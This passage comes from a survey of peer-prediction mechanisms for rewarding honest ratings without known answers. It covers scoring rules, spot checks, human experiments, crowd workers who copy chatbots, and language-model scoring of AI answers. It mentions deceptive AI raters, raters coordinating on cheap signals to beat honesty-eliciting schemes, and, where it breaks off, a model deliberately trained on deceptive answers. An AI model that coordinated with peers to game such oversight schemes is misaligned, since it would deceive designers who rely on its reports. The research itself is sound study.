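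Kong and colleagues repair the scheme in two steps. They first choose a scoring rule under which honesty earns more than any other equilibrium in which reports still depend on signals. In the running example, it is enough to pay 0.43 for a match on "good", 1 for a match on "bad" and nothing for a mismatch. Honesty then earns 0.38, and the next best equilibrium of this kind earns 0.36. But if all raters always say "bad", they each earn 1. The designer then adds a fine, which a rater pays whenever all the *other* raters give the same report. Raters cannot influence their own fines, so their best choices stay the same, but always giving the same answer no longer earns more than honesty.

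Honest raters sometimes agree unanimously too, and then they must pay the fine. In a small group this happens so often that honesty may no longer earn raters the most. The payments above work with about 31 raters. Kong and colleagues find that 30 are enough in another case, where the share of raters who see a given answer is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 90%.

The designer must know the prior to set these payments, and the method works only for questions with two answers that are not equally common. The Disagreement Mechanism in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* removes both restrictions but asks raters for predictions. Under either scheme, the designer relies on raters to settle on the equilibrium that pays best.

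A designer with many tasks doesn't need a fine to discourage constant answers. Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction, the determinant scheme and mutual information all pay zero on average for such answers. Kamble and colleagues' square-root rule would by itself pay 1 for them, but their scheme cancels the reward if everyone gives the same answer on every task.

Other schemes assume that most raters are already honest. In *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification*, Chen and Golab (2026) divide a reward among raters who vote with the majority and a penalty among the rest, and calculate which ratio of reward to penalty makes honesty worthwhile. Their analysis assumes that fewer than half of the raters ignore what they see, which would not hold if, say, most raters were deceptive AI systems.

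### Cheap signals that everyone shares

Raters can also agree without reading by basing their reports on something that varies from item to item and is visible at a glance. Suppose half of the AI answers are long, and length has nothing to do with soundness. If all raters call long answers "good" and short ones "bad", they always agree about the same answer, and they agree about two different answers only half the time. The table shows average payments in the running example:

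| Scheme | Honest | Always "good" | By length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement pay | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| Peer truth serum with the true frequencies | 1.28 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Peer prediction with the quadratic rule | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Agreement beyond chance | 0.105 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kamble and colleagues' scheme | 1.12 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Determinant scheme | 0.011 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Shannon's mutual information | 0.036 | 0 | 0.69 |

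Raters who judge by length score higher than honest raters under every scheme here. The gap is proportionally largest for the determinant scheme and mutual information. Two raters who measure length never disagree, whereas two careful judges often do.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that no detail-free scheme based only on raters' reports can avoid this problem. Suppose a scheme could honestly elicit either of two kinds of signal, and it pays raters at least as much for the first as for the second. The first could be an answer's length and the second its quality. Raters would then earn at least as much by reporting length, because their pay depends only on the reports and not on which kind of signal the reports came from. If judging quality takes effort and measuring length doesn't, they are strictly better off reporting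 length.

The theorem proves that such a situation exists for every scheme, but not that it arises in every set of tasks. Honesty can still be the best strategy if careful judgements agree closely enough that they earn more than any low-effort signal, by enough to justify the extra effort. A designer who doesn't know the signals can't tell whether this is true.

### Spot checks with and without peer prediction

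A few trusted judgements can show which kind of signal raters are reporting. Gao and colleagues consider a course in which teaching assistants grade a random share of the essays that students also grade. Students' pay for these essays depends on how closely their grades match the assistant's. For the other essays, the instructor can either use peer prediction or pay everyone the same fixed amount. They show that peer prediction can require more checks than fixed pay, even though it uses more information.

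In the running example, suppose that studying an answer costs a rater $1, that a point is worth $20, and that a specialist checks a share p of the answers for soundness. On checked answers, the designer pays raters for agreement beyond chance with the specialist instead of a peer. Honest raters match the specialist 81% of the time on the same answer and 60% of the time on different answers, so they average 0.21 points, while raters who go by length average zero.

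If unchecked answers pay a fixed amount, a rater compares 0.21p × $20 with the $1 cost of studying the answer. Honesty is the better choice if p is at least 24%, whatever the other raters do.

Now suppose the designer uses agreement beyond chance for the unchecked answers. These pay honest raters 0.105 and raters who go by length 0.5. The dollar's worth of effort equals 0.05 points, so honesty pays everyone more only if

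0.21p + 0.105(1 − p) − 0.05 > 0.5(1 − p)

which requires checking 74% of the answers. Alternatively, the designer can check so many answers that a single rater would abandon length while everyone else still goes by it. This rater gives up all the pay for agreeing with the others, so it takes checks on 77% of the answers.

Gao and colleagues prove that if raters earn more by all reporting the same low-effort signal than by being honest, even when honesty takes no extra effort and nobody checks their reports, then adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks required. Under some further conditions, the result covers every detail-free scheme they knew of, including the robust serum and the many-task schemes of Kamble and colleagues and of Dasgupta and Ghosh.

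Checks are necessary only because Gao and colleagues require honesty to pay everyone more than any other equilibrium. In the example, if the other raters are already honest, paying for agreement beyond chance makes honesty the best choice without any checks, because an honest rater earns $2.10 for a dollar's worth of effort.

They also assume that all raters see the same signal without effort, and that it points to each answer equally often. They argue that raters could always construct such a signal, for example from the item's name. But strangers would have to think of the same rule, and they seem much more likely to settle on length or tone than on an arbitrary code. Finally, they assume the designer wants to minimise checks and doesn't mind how much the raters earn, which suits grades and online badges better than wages.

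### How many checks peer prediction is worth

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They rate a peer-prediction scheme by the share of tasks a designer would have to check to motivate raters equally well. A scheme rated 0.5 motivates raters as well as checking half of the tasks would.

The rating depends on how strongly a rater's score responds to effort, compared with how much the score varies by chance. This matters because the designer in the model runs a tournament, ranking raters by score and paying them according to how many others they beat. If scores are very noisy, working harder hardly improves a rater's chance of beating anyone, so the prizes have to be larger.

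Xu and colleagues used error rates from a real crowdsourcing dataset to simulate 50 raters, who each judged 50 of 500 tasks with four possible answers. Agreement pay and the peer truth serum worked better than checking 60% of the tasks at getting raters to put in 60% of their full effort. Correlated Agreement and two mutual-information schemes did slightly worse than checking half the tasks. The determinant scheme performed poorly because its scores were very noisy.

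Xu and colleagues describe their results as refuting, or at least qualifying, the claim in Gao and colleagues' subtitle that peer prediction makes things worse. The results qualify the claim rather than refute it, because raters in the simulations always report what they see, and those who make no effort see random answers, so they have no signal they could agree on without effort. The ratings show how well a scheme rewards effort when raters don't coordinate, but not how many checks it takes to stop them from coordinating.

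### Paying only for what a glance misses

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, respond to Gao and colleagues by changing what raters report. They assume that careful raters know what careless ones would say. For instance, most people guess that Florida is the US state closest to Africa. Someone who knows it is Maine probably also knows others will say Florida. The designer can therefore ask for the superficial answer along with the careful one, and pay extra for information that the superficial answer doesn't contain.

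In their main example, raters judge essays for length, writing style and quality. Good essays are usually well written, and raters agree more about style than about quality. If the designer pays for mutual information, a rater who notes only the length earns 0.693, one who also judges the style earns 0.919, and one who also reads carefully enough to judge the quality earns 0.931, about 1% more.

The designer can instead measure how much a rater's reports help predict a peer's verdict on quality when the peer's reports on length and style are already known. On this measure, a careful reader scores 0.0115 and a skimmer 0.0041. The designer can make careful reading worthwhile for the two raters who find it easiest by giving this part of the score a very large weight, but that also magnifies any error in estimating such small quantities.

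With many tasks, the designer can get the same effect by comparing only items that look alike on the surface. In the running example, the designer would measure agreement beyond chance separately for long and short answers. Raters who judge by length then give the same report for every answer in a group and earn zero, while honest raters still earn 0.105.

This works only for superficial signals that the designer knows about or that some raters report. If the designer groups answers by length, raters can still coordinate on tone. Kong and Schoenebeck also describe a version that learns from the reports which signals are superficial, but it needs many tasks.

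### Raters who copy a chatbot

A chatbot's verdict is an especially tempting low-effort signal, because it takes seconds to get and looks like a real judgement. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Veselovsky and colleagues that as many as 40% of crowd workers used chatbots on a summarising task. Software that looks for machine-written prose can't detect chatbot use when the whole report is a click on "good" or "bad".

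But the designer can ask a chatbot too. Zhang and colleagues collect a model's answers to the same questions, group the questions by the model's answer, and apply Correlated Agreement within each group. The penalty for chance agreement therefore comes only from questions that the model answered the same way.

Suppose a chatbot in the running example is as accurate as a human rater, makes its mistakes independently of theirs, and gives every worker the same verdict on a given answer. Under ordinary agreement beyond chance, workers who all copy it earn 0.375, while honest workers earn 0.105. If the designer instead groups answers by the chatbot's verdict and scores each group separately, copiers earn zero because they always give the same report within a group. Honest workers earn 0.067 on answers the chatbot called "good" and 0.101 on those it called "bad", or 0.076 on average. They earn less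 than under the ordinary rule because the designer no longer pays for information already contained in the chatbot's verdict.

Real models don't always repeat themselves, so two copiers may share information that the designer's sample lacks. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove two guarantees:

- No strategy can earn more than a small amount above honesty if, given the designer's sample, a copier's answer says almost nothing about the truth, and two copiers' answers are almost unrelated once the truth is known as well.
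- Honesty beats simple cheating, such as copying or guessing on some of the questions, under a weaker condition. Given the designer's sample, two honest workers' answers must be more closely related than two copiers' answers, or than a copier's and an honest worker's.

Zhang and colleagues tested these conditions with five language models on two datasets. One contained 3,459 social media comments that workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other contained 10,461 comparisons between pairs of AI answers. The stronger condition generally failed, because two answers from the same model remained related even after accounting for a third. The weaker condition held when the designer used the same model as the cheaters. If the designer doesn't know which model the cheaters use, they suggest calculating a worker's score with each likely model and keeping the lowest.

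They then replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows how often an honest worker outscored a cheater, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The figures are averages over different mixtures of cheaters, and those in brackets mark the worst tenth of the mixtures.

| Dataset | Agreement pay | Correlated Agreement | Estimated error rates | Grouped by the model's answer |
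|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Comparisons of AI answers | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.85 (0.77) |

Grouping made little difference for the comments but a large difference for the comparisons, where the older methods sometimes ranked cheaters above honest workers. The model's answers to half of the questions were usually enough for the designer to do better than ordinary Correlated Agreement. The older methods also worked well when cheaters were rare or used many different models, because such cheaters stand out from the other workers.

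The test treats all the original workers as honest, although some may have been cheating. The five models in the study, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are far weaker than current ones, so the results are weak evidence about today's models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if models greatly surpass people, any remaining agreement among people beyond the model's answer may reflect shared mistakes, which the score would reward. The method also assumes that the designer wants human judgement. If the raters are AI systems, they may share a model's mistakes without copying anything.

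### How few checks can be enough

In the example with a fixed payment for unchecked answers, the share of answers that the designer must check is

cost of effort / (value of a point × 0.21)

This is 24% if a point is worth $20, and 2.4% if it is worth $200. In theory, a designer could check almost nothing if enough money depended on each check, but budgets are limited. Xu and colleagues also note that most real applications don't allow negative payments, so the designer can't rely on rare but severe fines.

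Checks can also affect more raters if raters check one another. Gao and colleagues describe a peer-grading scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in a tree. The instructor checks the students at the top, and each layer below is scored against the layer above. If the top layer has a strong enough reason to be honest, so does the next one, and so on down the tree, which makes honesty the only equilibrium. However, students must know which layer they are in.

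In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) calculate the fewest checks needed for a related problem. Students take an exam at home and report their own scores, from 0 to 1. The instructor can make some of them retake it in class. Every student wants a high grade, and the instructor must make honesty a dominant strategy and never give an honest student less than their true score.

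The best scheme has a cutoff, say 0.5. Anyone who reports a score up to 0.5 gets 0.5 without a check. Anyone who reports a higher score t gets t, but has to retake the exam with probability

(t − 0.5) / (t + f)

and gets −f if the report proves false. If the lowest possible grade is zero, f is zero, and a student who claims 0.8 faces a check with probability 0.375. A liar who claims 0.8 therefore expects 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is what any student can get without lying. The same is true of every other false claim above the cutoff.

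The instructor can check fewer students by grading weak students generously. A higher cutoff means fewer checks but more inflated grades. Meir and colleagues prove that no scheme meeting their requirements can achieve both fewer checks and less inflation. If scores are distributed as they are on the SAT, a US college admissions test, checking 20% of students keeps the average inflation below 5% of the full grade.

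The same idea could apply to raters who state their own accuracy and receive pay that depends on it. But a few golden questions measure accuracy only roughly, so a designer who punished every discrepancy would sometimes punish honest raters. For such noisy checks, Meir and colleagues propose a scheme in which a person who reports t faces a check with probability t. Without a check, the grade is t + 0.25. With one, it is twice the measured score minus 0.75. If the true average score is s, the expected grade is

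0.25 + 2st − t²

which is highest when t equals s. But if all scores are equally common, this scheme checks half of the people, and the grade after a check can be as low as −0.75. If grades cannot be negative, Meir and colleagues conjecture that nothing beats a simple mixture of checking everyone and giving everyone full marks.

A designer who knows more about the raters can check them less often. Gao and colleagues suggested that the chance of a check could depend on the reports, and Meir and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose the designer knows that exactly ten raters are 90% accurate and the rest are 70% accurate. If eleven claim 90%, the designer checks all eleven and pays each according to a scoring rule that favours honesty. The only equilibrium is for everyone to be honest, so the designer never has to check anyone, even though the checks would be noisy. Meir and colleagues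 call this a toy scheme, since a designer is unlikely to know exactly how many raters have each level of accuracy.

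## Experiments with people

All the proofs so far assume that raters choose whichever report earns the most on average. Few researchers have tested whether real people respond to the payments this way. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes and found the evidence on them limited and generally weak, too weak to recommend using them in science, policy or business yet.

### Measuring honesty without the truth

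Experimenters, like designers, find it hard to tell whether a reward made answers more honest when nobody knows the right answers. Many researchers get around this by scoring old data. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated several schemes on three million grades that students on edX courses had given one another. Such simulations can show how much the scores vary, but as with the sushi rankings, nobody received the payments. Lehmann considers them fruitless as tests of honesty, because the schemes are supposed to change behaviour.

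Lehmann argues that only randomised trials can provide convincing evidence, and that they should compare a scheme with paying people a fixed fee for their answers. In two existing trials, the participants did no better than random guessing, so they had little knowledge for a payment to bring out. Most trials paid a fixed bonus to the top scorers, often the top third, instead of paying everyone according to their score. A rater just below the cutoff may then do best to gamble on an unusual answer.

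To detect lies, researchers have to build a known truth into the experiment. For example, they can ask about things that don't exist, or have people report coin tosses, about half of which should land heads.

When a trial finds an improvement, the cause can be unclear. Most trials test Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the crowd predicted. Participants are usually told that honest answers earn the most, and they have to predict other people's answers, which may make them think harder about their own. Any effect could come from the payments, the promise that honesty pays, or the prediction question. Lehmann uses the term "intimidation method" for making this promise without explaining the scheme, and notes that it works only because participants trust the promise, whether or not a real scheme exists.

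### Claiming to know things that don't exist

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names, brands, films and technical terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. In the first experiment, with 133 people, the serum group heard that honest answers score higher and that the top third of scorers would earn $25. In the comparison group, a random third earned $25. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. In the second experiment, with 117 students, this bonus rose to 25 cents, the serum group earned money in proportion to their scores, and people saw their earnings after each item.

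The table shows the share of invented items that people claimed to recognise:

| | Flat pay | Flat pay and a bonus for claims | Truth serum | Truth serum and a bonus for claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

Without the bonus, the serum hardly changed the share of real items people claimed to know (57% with it and 58% without it in the first experiment, and 54% and 58% in the second), so they were not just denying that they knew any of the items.

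Some of the false claims were probably sincere. In the second experiment, 54% of the serum group said they knew the invented term "interjunction", about the same share as under flat pay. Presumably they did so because it looks like "interjection". The serum lowered the share who claimed to know Vicente Fox, a real former president of Mexico, by 19 percentage points. The additional people who claimed to know him under flat pay may have been boasting, or the serum may have made people too cautious.

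The scores also depended on how honest the rest of the group was. In the first experiment, claiming an invented item scored −0.99 in the serum group and denying it scored 0.34. Weaver and Prelec also calculated scores for the group that had a bonus for claims but no serum. There, the serum's formula would have rewarded lying, with a score of 0.23 for claiming an invented item and 0.08 for denying it.

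A third experiment removed both the promise and the prediction question. Weaver and Prelec paid 27 people using the scores from the second experiment and told them only that their earnings would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants. They claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items overall, but the share fell as the survey went on, and by the last quarter it was lower than in the flat-pay group from the second experiment. This suggests that people can learn from the payments alone, although the sample is tiny and the comparison group came from another experiment. The scores were also fixed in advance from the answers of a mostly honest group, whereas in a live scheme they would shift if other raters lied.

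Weaver and Prelec also compared the serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. Among 70 people who earned 15 cents per claim, those who signed the oath claimed 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% under the serum.

Their last experiment asked 114 people to vote on whether everyone in their group should give $4 to a US arts agency. In real votes, 44% were in favour. In hypothetical votes, 76% were, but this fell to 47% among people told that the serum would reward honesty. (Lehmann mistakenly reports these shares of votes as shares of earnings.) The groups averaged fewer than 30 people, so a sizeable bias may have remained undetected. In a similar experiment by Barrage and Lee (2010), which Lehmann summarises, support was 40% in real votes, 81% in hypothetical ones and 66% with the promise. In that experiment, the promise worked only on women and on people with little experience of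 such experiments.

### Confessions, coins and dice

*Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) tested the Bayesian truth serum in an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists. Those who were told that the serum rewards truthful answers admitted to more questionable practices, especially ones that respondents considered hard to defend. The additional admissions indicate greater honesty if few people confess to things they haven't done.

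Lehmann describes the increase as slight and doubts that the payments caused it. The payments went to charity because the survey was anonymous. Respondents also estimated how many of the psychologists who had used a practice would admit it. That question implies that some respondents would lie, but the serum's incentives depend on everyone else being honest.

In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues asked people to toss a coin five times and paid them a cent for each head they reported. The 2,032 people in the control group reported tails on 43% of tosses. The other 1,822, who were told that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the top third of scorers would earn 50 cents, reported tails on 47%. If half of all tosses landed tails, the control group reported 14% of its tails as heads and the other group 6%.

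The serum's payments can't explain this improvement. Each person's coin toss is independent of everyone else's, so a report of "heads" has the same expected score whichever way the coin landed. The prediction question came after the tosses, so it can't have affected them either. Frank and colleagues also paid a control group more and found no increase in honesty. The promise is therefore the likely cause.

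A second experiment used dice, with about 1,000 people in each of three groups. People reported five rolls and earned more for higher numbers. A statistic measured how far the reported rolls were from what honest reporting would produce. It was 387 in the control group, 148 among people who heard the promise, and 101 among people who also saw the current score for each answer. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the promise alone may work only as a threat, and that the threat of an angry god might work as well.

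*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* compared 14 ways of motivating people to judge content, including rewards and penalties for accuracy or agreement. According to Lehmann, describing the truth serum to people produced more accurate reports than paying them for matching the correct answers.

### Separating the explanations

Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, designed an experiment to separate the possible causes. An earlier study by Schoenegger had found that the serum changed people's answers to four of seven philosophical questions, on topics such as torture and free will. The new study put the same questions to 706 people in the UK and fixed the analysis in advance. It had four groups:

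- One received a flat fee and made predictions only after answering all the questions.
- One did the same, but heard that the best third of responses would earn a bonus of £1.
- One received the flat fee and made a prediction alongside each answer.
- One had the full truth serum, with the promise, the bonus and a prediction alongside each answer.

The serum group's answers did not differ significantly from the flat-fee group's on any of the seven questions, though one question, with a p-value of 0.007006, narrowly missed the threshold of 0.007. The average difference was 0.087, compared with 0.117 in the earlier study, on a scale where 0.1 conventionally counts as small.

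The experiment gives little support to the idea that prediction questions change people's own answers, though it may have been too small to detect slight effects. When the researchers allowed for chance variation in both groups being compared, they found no significant difference between any two of the four groups. Another test found that making predictions alongside the answers changed the answers to one question, but it ignored chance variation in the flat-fee group's answers.

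These participants had no obvious reason to lie about their views on free will. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022), whose study Lehmann summarises, also found that the serum made no difference when they asked people about their health, well-being and language skills. It had a small effect when they pre-selected an answer, which tempts people to leave it unchanged. The largest effects in Weaver and Prelec's experiments also came when people earned money for false claims. Perhaps the promise does little unless something tempts people to answer untruthfully.

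People's predictions of others' answers can be useful in themselves. Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024), in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, asked 1,590 Democrats and Republicans whether statements on topics such as abortion and gun control counted as arguments, whatever they thought of the conclusion. People then estimated what others would answer on average. The two parties differed less in these estimates than in their own judgements. In the first experiment, offering some people a bonus for accurate estimates made no noteworthy difference. A designer who wants labels with less partisan bias might therefore use the estimates as labels, although this would hide differences that matter to anyone studying what each group thinks.

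### When people can see how the payments work

Most participants in these experiments knew little about how their pay was calculated, but *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) showed people the full payment table for a version of peer prediction. Players imagined visiting one of two houses on Halloween and secretly receiving a sweet. One house gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and otherwise they give gummy bears. Each player then reported which sweet they had received, and their pay depended on the other players' reports. The same three or four players repeated this for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of one another's reports. The 1,988 participants included a group that received flat pay.

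The researchers tested four payment tables, with about 100 games for each. The amounts below are average dollars per round:

| Payment table | If all are honest | If all always give the same report | Games that settled on uninformative reports | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.50 for "M&M's", 1.20 for "gummy bears" | 46% on "M&M's" | At most 5% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.50 for either | 36% on "gummy bears" | At most 5% |
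| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 for either | 11% on random reports, under 5% on a three-to-one split | None |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.15 for either | Under 2% | None |

With the first two tables, players often found the uninformative equilibria that paid more than honesty. Miller and colleagues had expected honesty to be the natural choice when raters can't easily communicate, but these players coordinated just by watching one another's reports. The other two tables made identical reports unattractive but didn't make the players honest. With the fourth table, they earned an average of 0.57, more than the 0.50 they would have earned if they had all been honest.

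Under flat pay, two thirds of players were honest in every round. They also played alone, without seeing anyone else's reports, so the payments may not account for the whole difference. Lehmann adds that the game was unusually easy to exploit and that honesty took no effort. If raters have to study something before they can answer, flat pay gives them no reason to study it.

Another experiment in Lehmann's review, by Baillon and colleagues, did require effort. Participants guessed which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one, and could do an extra task to draw a marble from it before deciding. One group received flat pay, one bet on the true box, and one bet on how other participants would answer. The researchers explained the payments in full and never said that honesty would pay. People who bet on one another's answers did more of the extra tasks than those on flat pay, but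 fewer than those who bet on the truth. This supports the idea that peer-based payments can motivate effort without a promise that honesty pays. Unlike in the Halloween game, identical reports would not have paid, because no bets take place if everyone gives the same answer.

Peer-based pay can also improve forecasts. Karger and colleagues (2021), whose trial Lehmann also summarises, divided 1,284 people into three groups. One group was paid nothing for accuracy, one was paid for accurate forecasts, and one was paid for matching a skilled panel's forecasts. Both kinds of payment improved accuracy, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. But the panel's own pay depended on the real outcomes, so participants may have treated its forecasts as a stand-in for the truth. Two trials of the peer truth serum, one with students grading each other and one with online workers,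 found small improvements in data quality after the researchers explained the serum's basic features.

### When details make reports worse

Even a reward based on the truth can mislead people who study it closely. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the probability that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them to report it. Each student received a chance of winning $8, calculated by the quadratic rule from the student's report and the urn's colour. Miller and colleagues suggested this lottery-ticket payment for raters who dislike risk.

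All the students heard that accurate reports gave them the best chance of winning. But the groups, of about 60 students each, received different amounts of detail:

| What students learned about their chances | False reports |
|---|---|
| The chances for every possible report | 41.5% |
| The same, plus a calculator that combined them | 32.5% |
| No numbers | 21.7% |

Another group of students learned their chances only from feedback after each round. They gave false reports 22% of the time in the first two rounds and 34% in the last two.

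Students who saw the numbers gave reports closer to 50%. If the probability of red is 0.8, an honest report wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% when it is blue, or 84% overall. A report of 0.7 wins 91% of the time when the urn is red and 51% when it is blue, or 83% overall. Some students apparently preferred the better odds if the urn was blue, which lowered their overall chance of winning by only one percentage point. The distortion can also change a study's conclusions. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, the finding that men are more overconfident than women disappeared if participants saw the numbers.

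Peer prediction payments can tempt raters in a similar way. In the running example, a report of "good" can earn a negative score under the quadratic rule, but a report of "bad" cannot. A rater who saw "good" might therefore report "bad" to be safe, even though honesty pays more on average. If raters react as these students did, publishing the possible scores could lead them to report "bad" too often.

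### What a designer can assume about raters

These experiments give a designer little reason to assume that raters will work out which report has the highest expected payment. People who answer only a few questions depend largely on what the designer tells them. A short statement that honest reports pay best seems to work better than a table of payments, and the designer can still give the details on request. Only one of the 60 students in Danz and colleagues' group without numbers asked for them.

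The statement should also be true, which is hard to guarantee. Lehmann describes a survey of energy experts that used the truth serum. For oil prices in Australia, forecasts of a rise of 11–25% and of more than 50% both scored well, while a forecast between the two scored negatively. An expert who expected a rise of 40% would have been penalized for saying so. Lehmann warns that participants who discover such cases may stop believing what researchers tell them.

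Raters who return many times can learn from their earnings without understanding the payment formula. This learning made raters more honest in Weaver and Prelec's third experiment, but in the Halloween game it often led them to uninformative reports. For returning raters, a designer should choose a scheme that pays less for uninformative reports than for honesty, and avoid showing raters one another's answers. These measures may not be enough, since no group settled on honesty under the fourth payment table.

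If honesty is easy and nobody gains from lying, a flat fee may work as well as the scheme. A designer can test this by randomly assigning raters to one or the other and comparing their accuracy on a few questions with known answers.

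## Scoring AI answers with a language model in place of known beliefs

Ordinary peer prediction turns each report into a forecast of the peer's report, so the designer needs a table of the raters' beliefs, which has two rows and two columns in the running example. If raters write a paragraph instead of clicking "good" or "bad", the table would have a row and a column for every possible paragraph. The designer couldn't fill it in from past reports, and raters couldn't state a probability for everything a peer might write.

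A language model can calculate a probability for any text. It can estimate how probable a peer's paragraph is, both with and without another rater's paragraph as context. An expert model is a language model used to make these two estimates.

### Written reviews

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses an expert model to score reviews written by people. A review's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a peer's review when given the review being scored. This is ordinary peer prediction with the logarithmic rule, except that the probabilities come from a language model.

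The proof requires the expert model's forecasts to be nearly right. For every review, its forecast must score on average at most ε below the correct forecast. A reviewer can then gain at most ε by submitting a false review. If the designer raises the payment per point to compensate reviewers for the effort of careful reading, the possible gain from lying grows by the same factor.

Two reviews can resemble each other merely because they share a style or summarize the same abstract. Lu and colleagues therefore have a language model rewrite all reviews in a standard format before scoring them. In a second version, they also give the expert model the paper's abstract before it makes its forecast, so a review that only repeats the abstract receives almost no extra score.

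Lu and colleagues tested both versions on reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. In 500 random draws, they replaced a human review with one by GPT-4, which lowered the score by an average of 2.9, or 5.4 if the expert model had read the abstract. Reviews by the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered it by 10.0 without the abstract and 9.2 with it. But the change varied a lot between reviews. Assuming a normal distribution, which roughly fits, a human review scores higher than one by GPT-4 only about 56% of the time without the abstract and 64% with it. The scores are therefore better for comparing groups of reviews than for judging a single one. They did not test reviewers who were trying to exploit the scheme.

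In *Elicitation GPT*, Wu and Hartline (2024) score students' reviews of homework against an instructor's review. They estimate how common each point is from the instructor's reviews of other answers to the same problem, so they don't rely on a language model's probabilities. Their method requires trustworthy reference reviews, which a designer who cannot check answers doesn't have.

### Answers that help predict other answers

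Qiu and colleagues score AI answers in a similar way. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. As in Schoenebeck and Yu's scheme with a source, a target and an expert, each participant takes turns as source and target, and an expert model makes the predictions. The source earns

ln Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − ln Pr(target's answer)

Targets earn nothing, but participants don't know which role they have when they answer.

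The researchers obtain the probabilities by showing the expert model three earlier questions with the source's and the target's answers, followed by the new question and the source's answer. They then feed it the target's real answer piece by piece and record the probability it assigns to each piece. For the second term, they repeat this without the source's answers. The answers include several hundred words of reasoning, which affect the score much more than the final result does.

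If the expert model has the right beliefs in the running example, the scores are:

| | Target says "good" | Target says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Source says "good" | 0.09 | −0.33 |
| Source says "bad" | −0.33 | 0.61 |

A rater who saw "bad" expects to score 0.10 by reporting honestly and −0.10 by lying. A rater who saw "good" expects 0.01 for honesty and −0.16 for lying. Honest raters score 0.036 on average, which is the Shannon mutual information between their reports.

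### What the two theorems promise

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes that all participants and expert models share one prior. Under that assumption, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. The scheme also gives the expert models an incentive to be honest by rewarding them with the logarithmic score of their predictions. The proof shows that lying never earns more than honesty, but it doesn't rule out that lying sometimes earns the same.

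The claim about other equilibria holds only if the expert model's predictions reflect how the participants behave. Suppose all raters in the running example say "good" whatever they see. If the model's predictions account for this, it predicts "good" with certainty, with or without the source's answer, so everyone scores zero. If its predictions still assume honest reports, the raters score 0.09 each time, more than twice the honest average. Under that same assumption, they would score 0.61 if they all said "bad". In the experiments, the researchers did not retrain the expert model as the participants changed, so its predictions could adjust to their behaviour only through the earlier answers it was given.

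The second theorem allows priors to differ. Each participant and each expert model draws its prior independently from the same population, and the designer averages the expert models' probabilities before taking logarithms. With n participants and m expert models, honest answering is an approximate equilibrium if both n and m are at least

(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here ε is the most a participant can gain by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. I₀ is the most that seeing one answer can change the log probability of another, and L₀ is the most that two priors can differ in the log probability they give an answer. |A| is the number of possible answers.

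Suppose the raters' priors for a sound answer range from 0.5 to 0.7. Then I₀ is 0.61 and L₀ is 0.34. Honest raters earn only about 0.04, so a useful ε might be 0.01. If δ is 5%, the formula requires about 7,400 participants and as many expert models.

Written answers make the requirement far larger. There are so many possible texts of up to 1,023 characters that the logarithm in the formula is about 5,000. The formula then requires about 80,000 participants even if ε equals I₀ + L₀, a value of ε too large to be useful. The proof also has ε² where the theorem has ε, and if ε² is correct, even more participants would be required.

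The formula gives a sufficient number of participants, and far fewer may be enough in practice. But the experiments mostly used a handful of participants and a single expert model, so the theorem cannot explain their results.

### Training a deceptive model to be honest

The training experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Qiu and colleagues trained it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore its honesty without using any correct answers.

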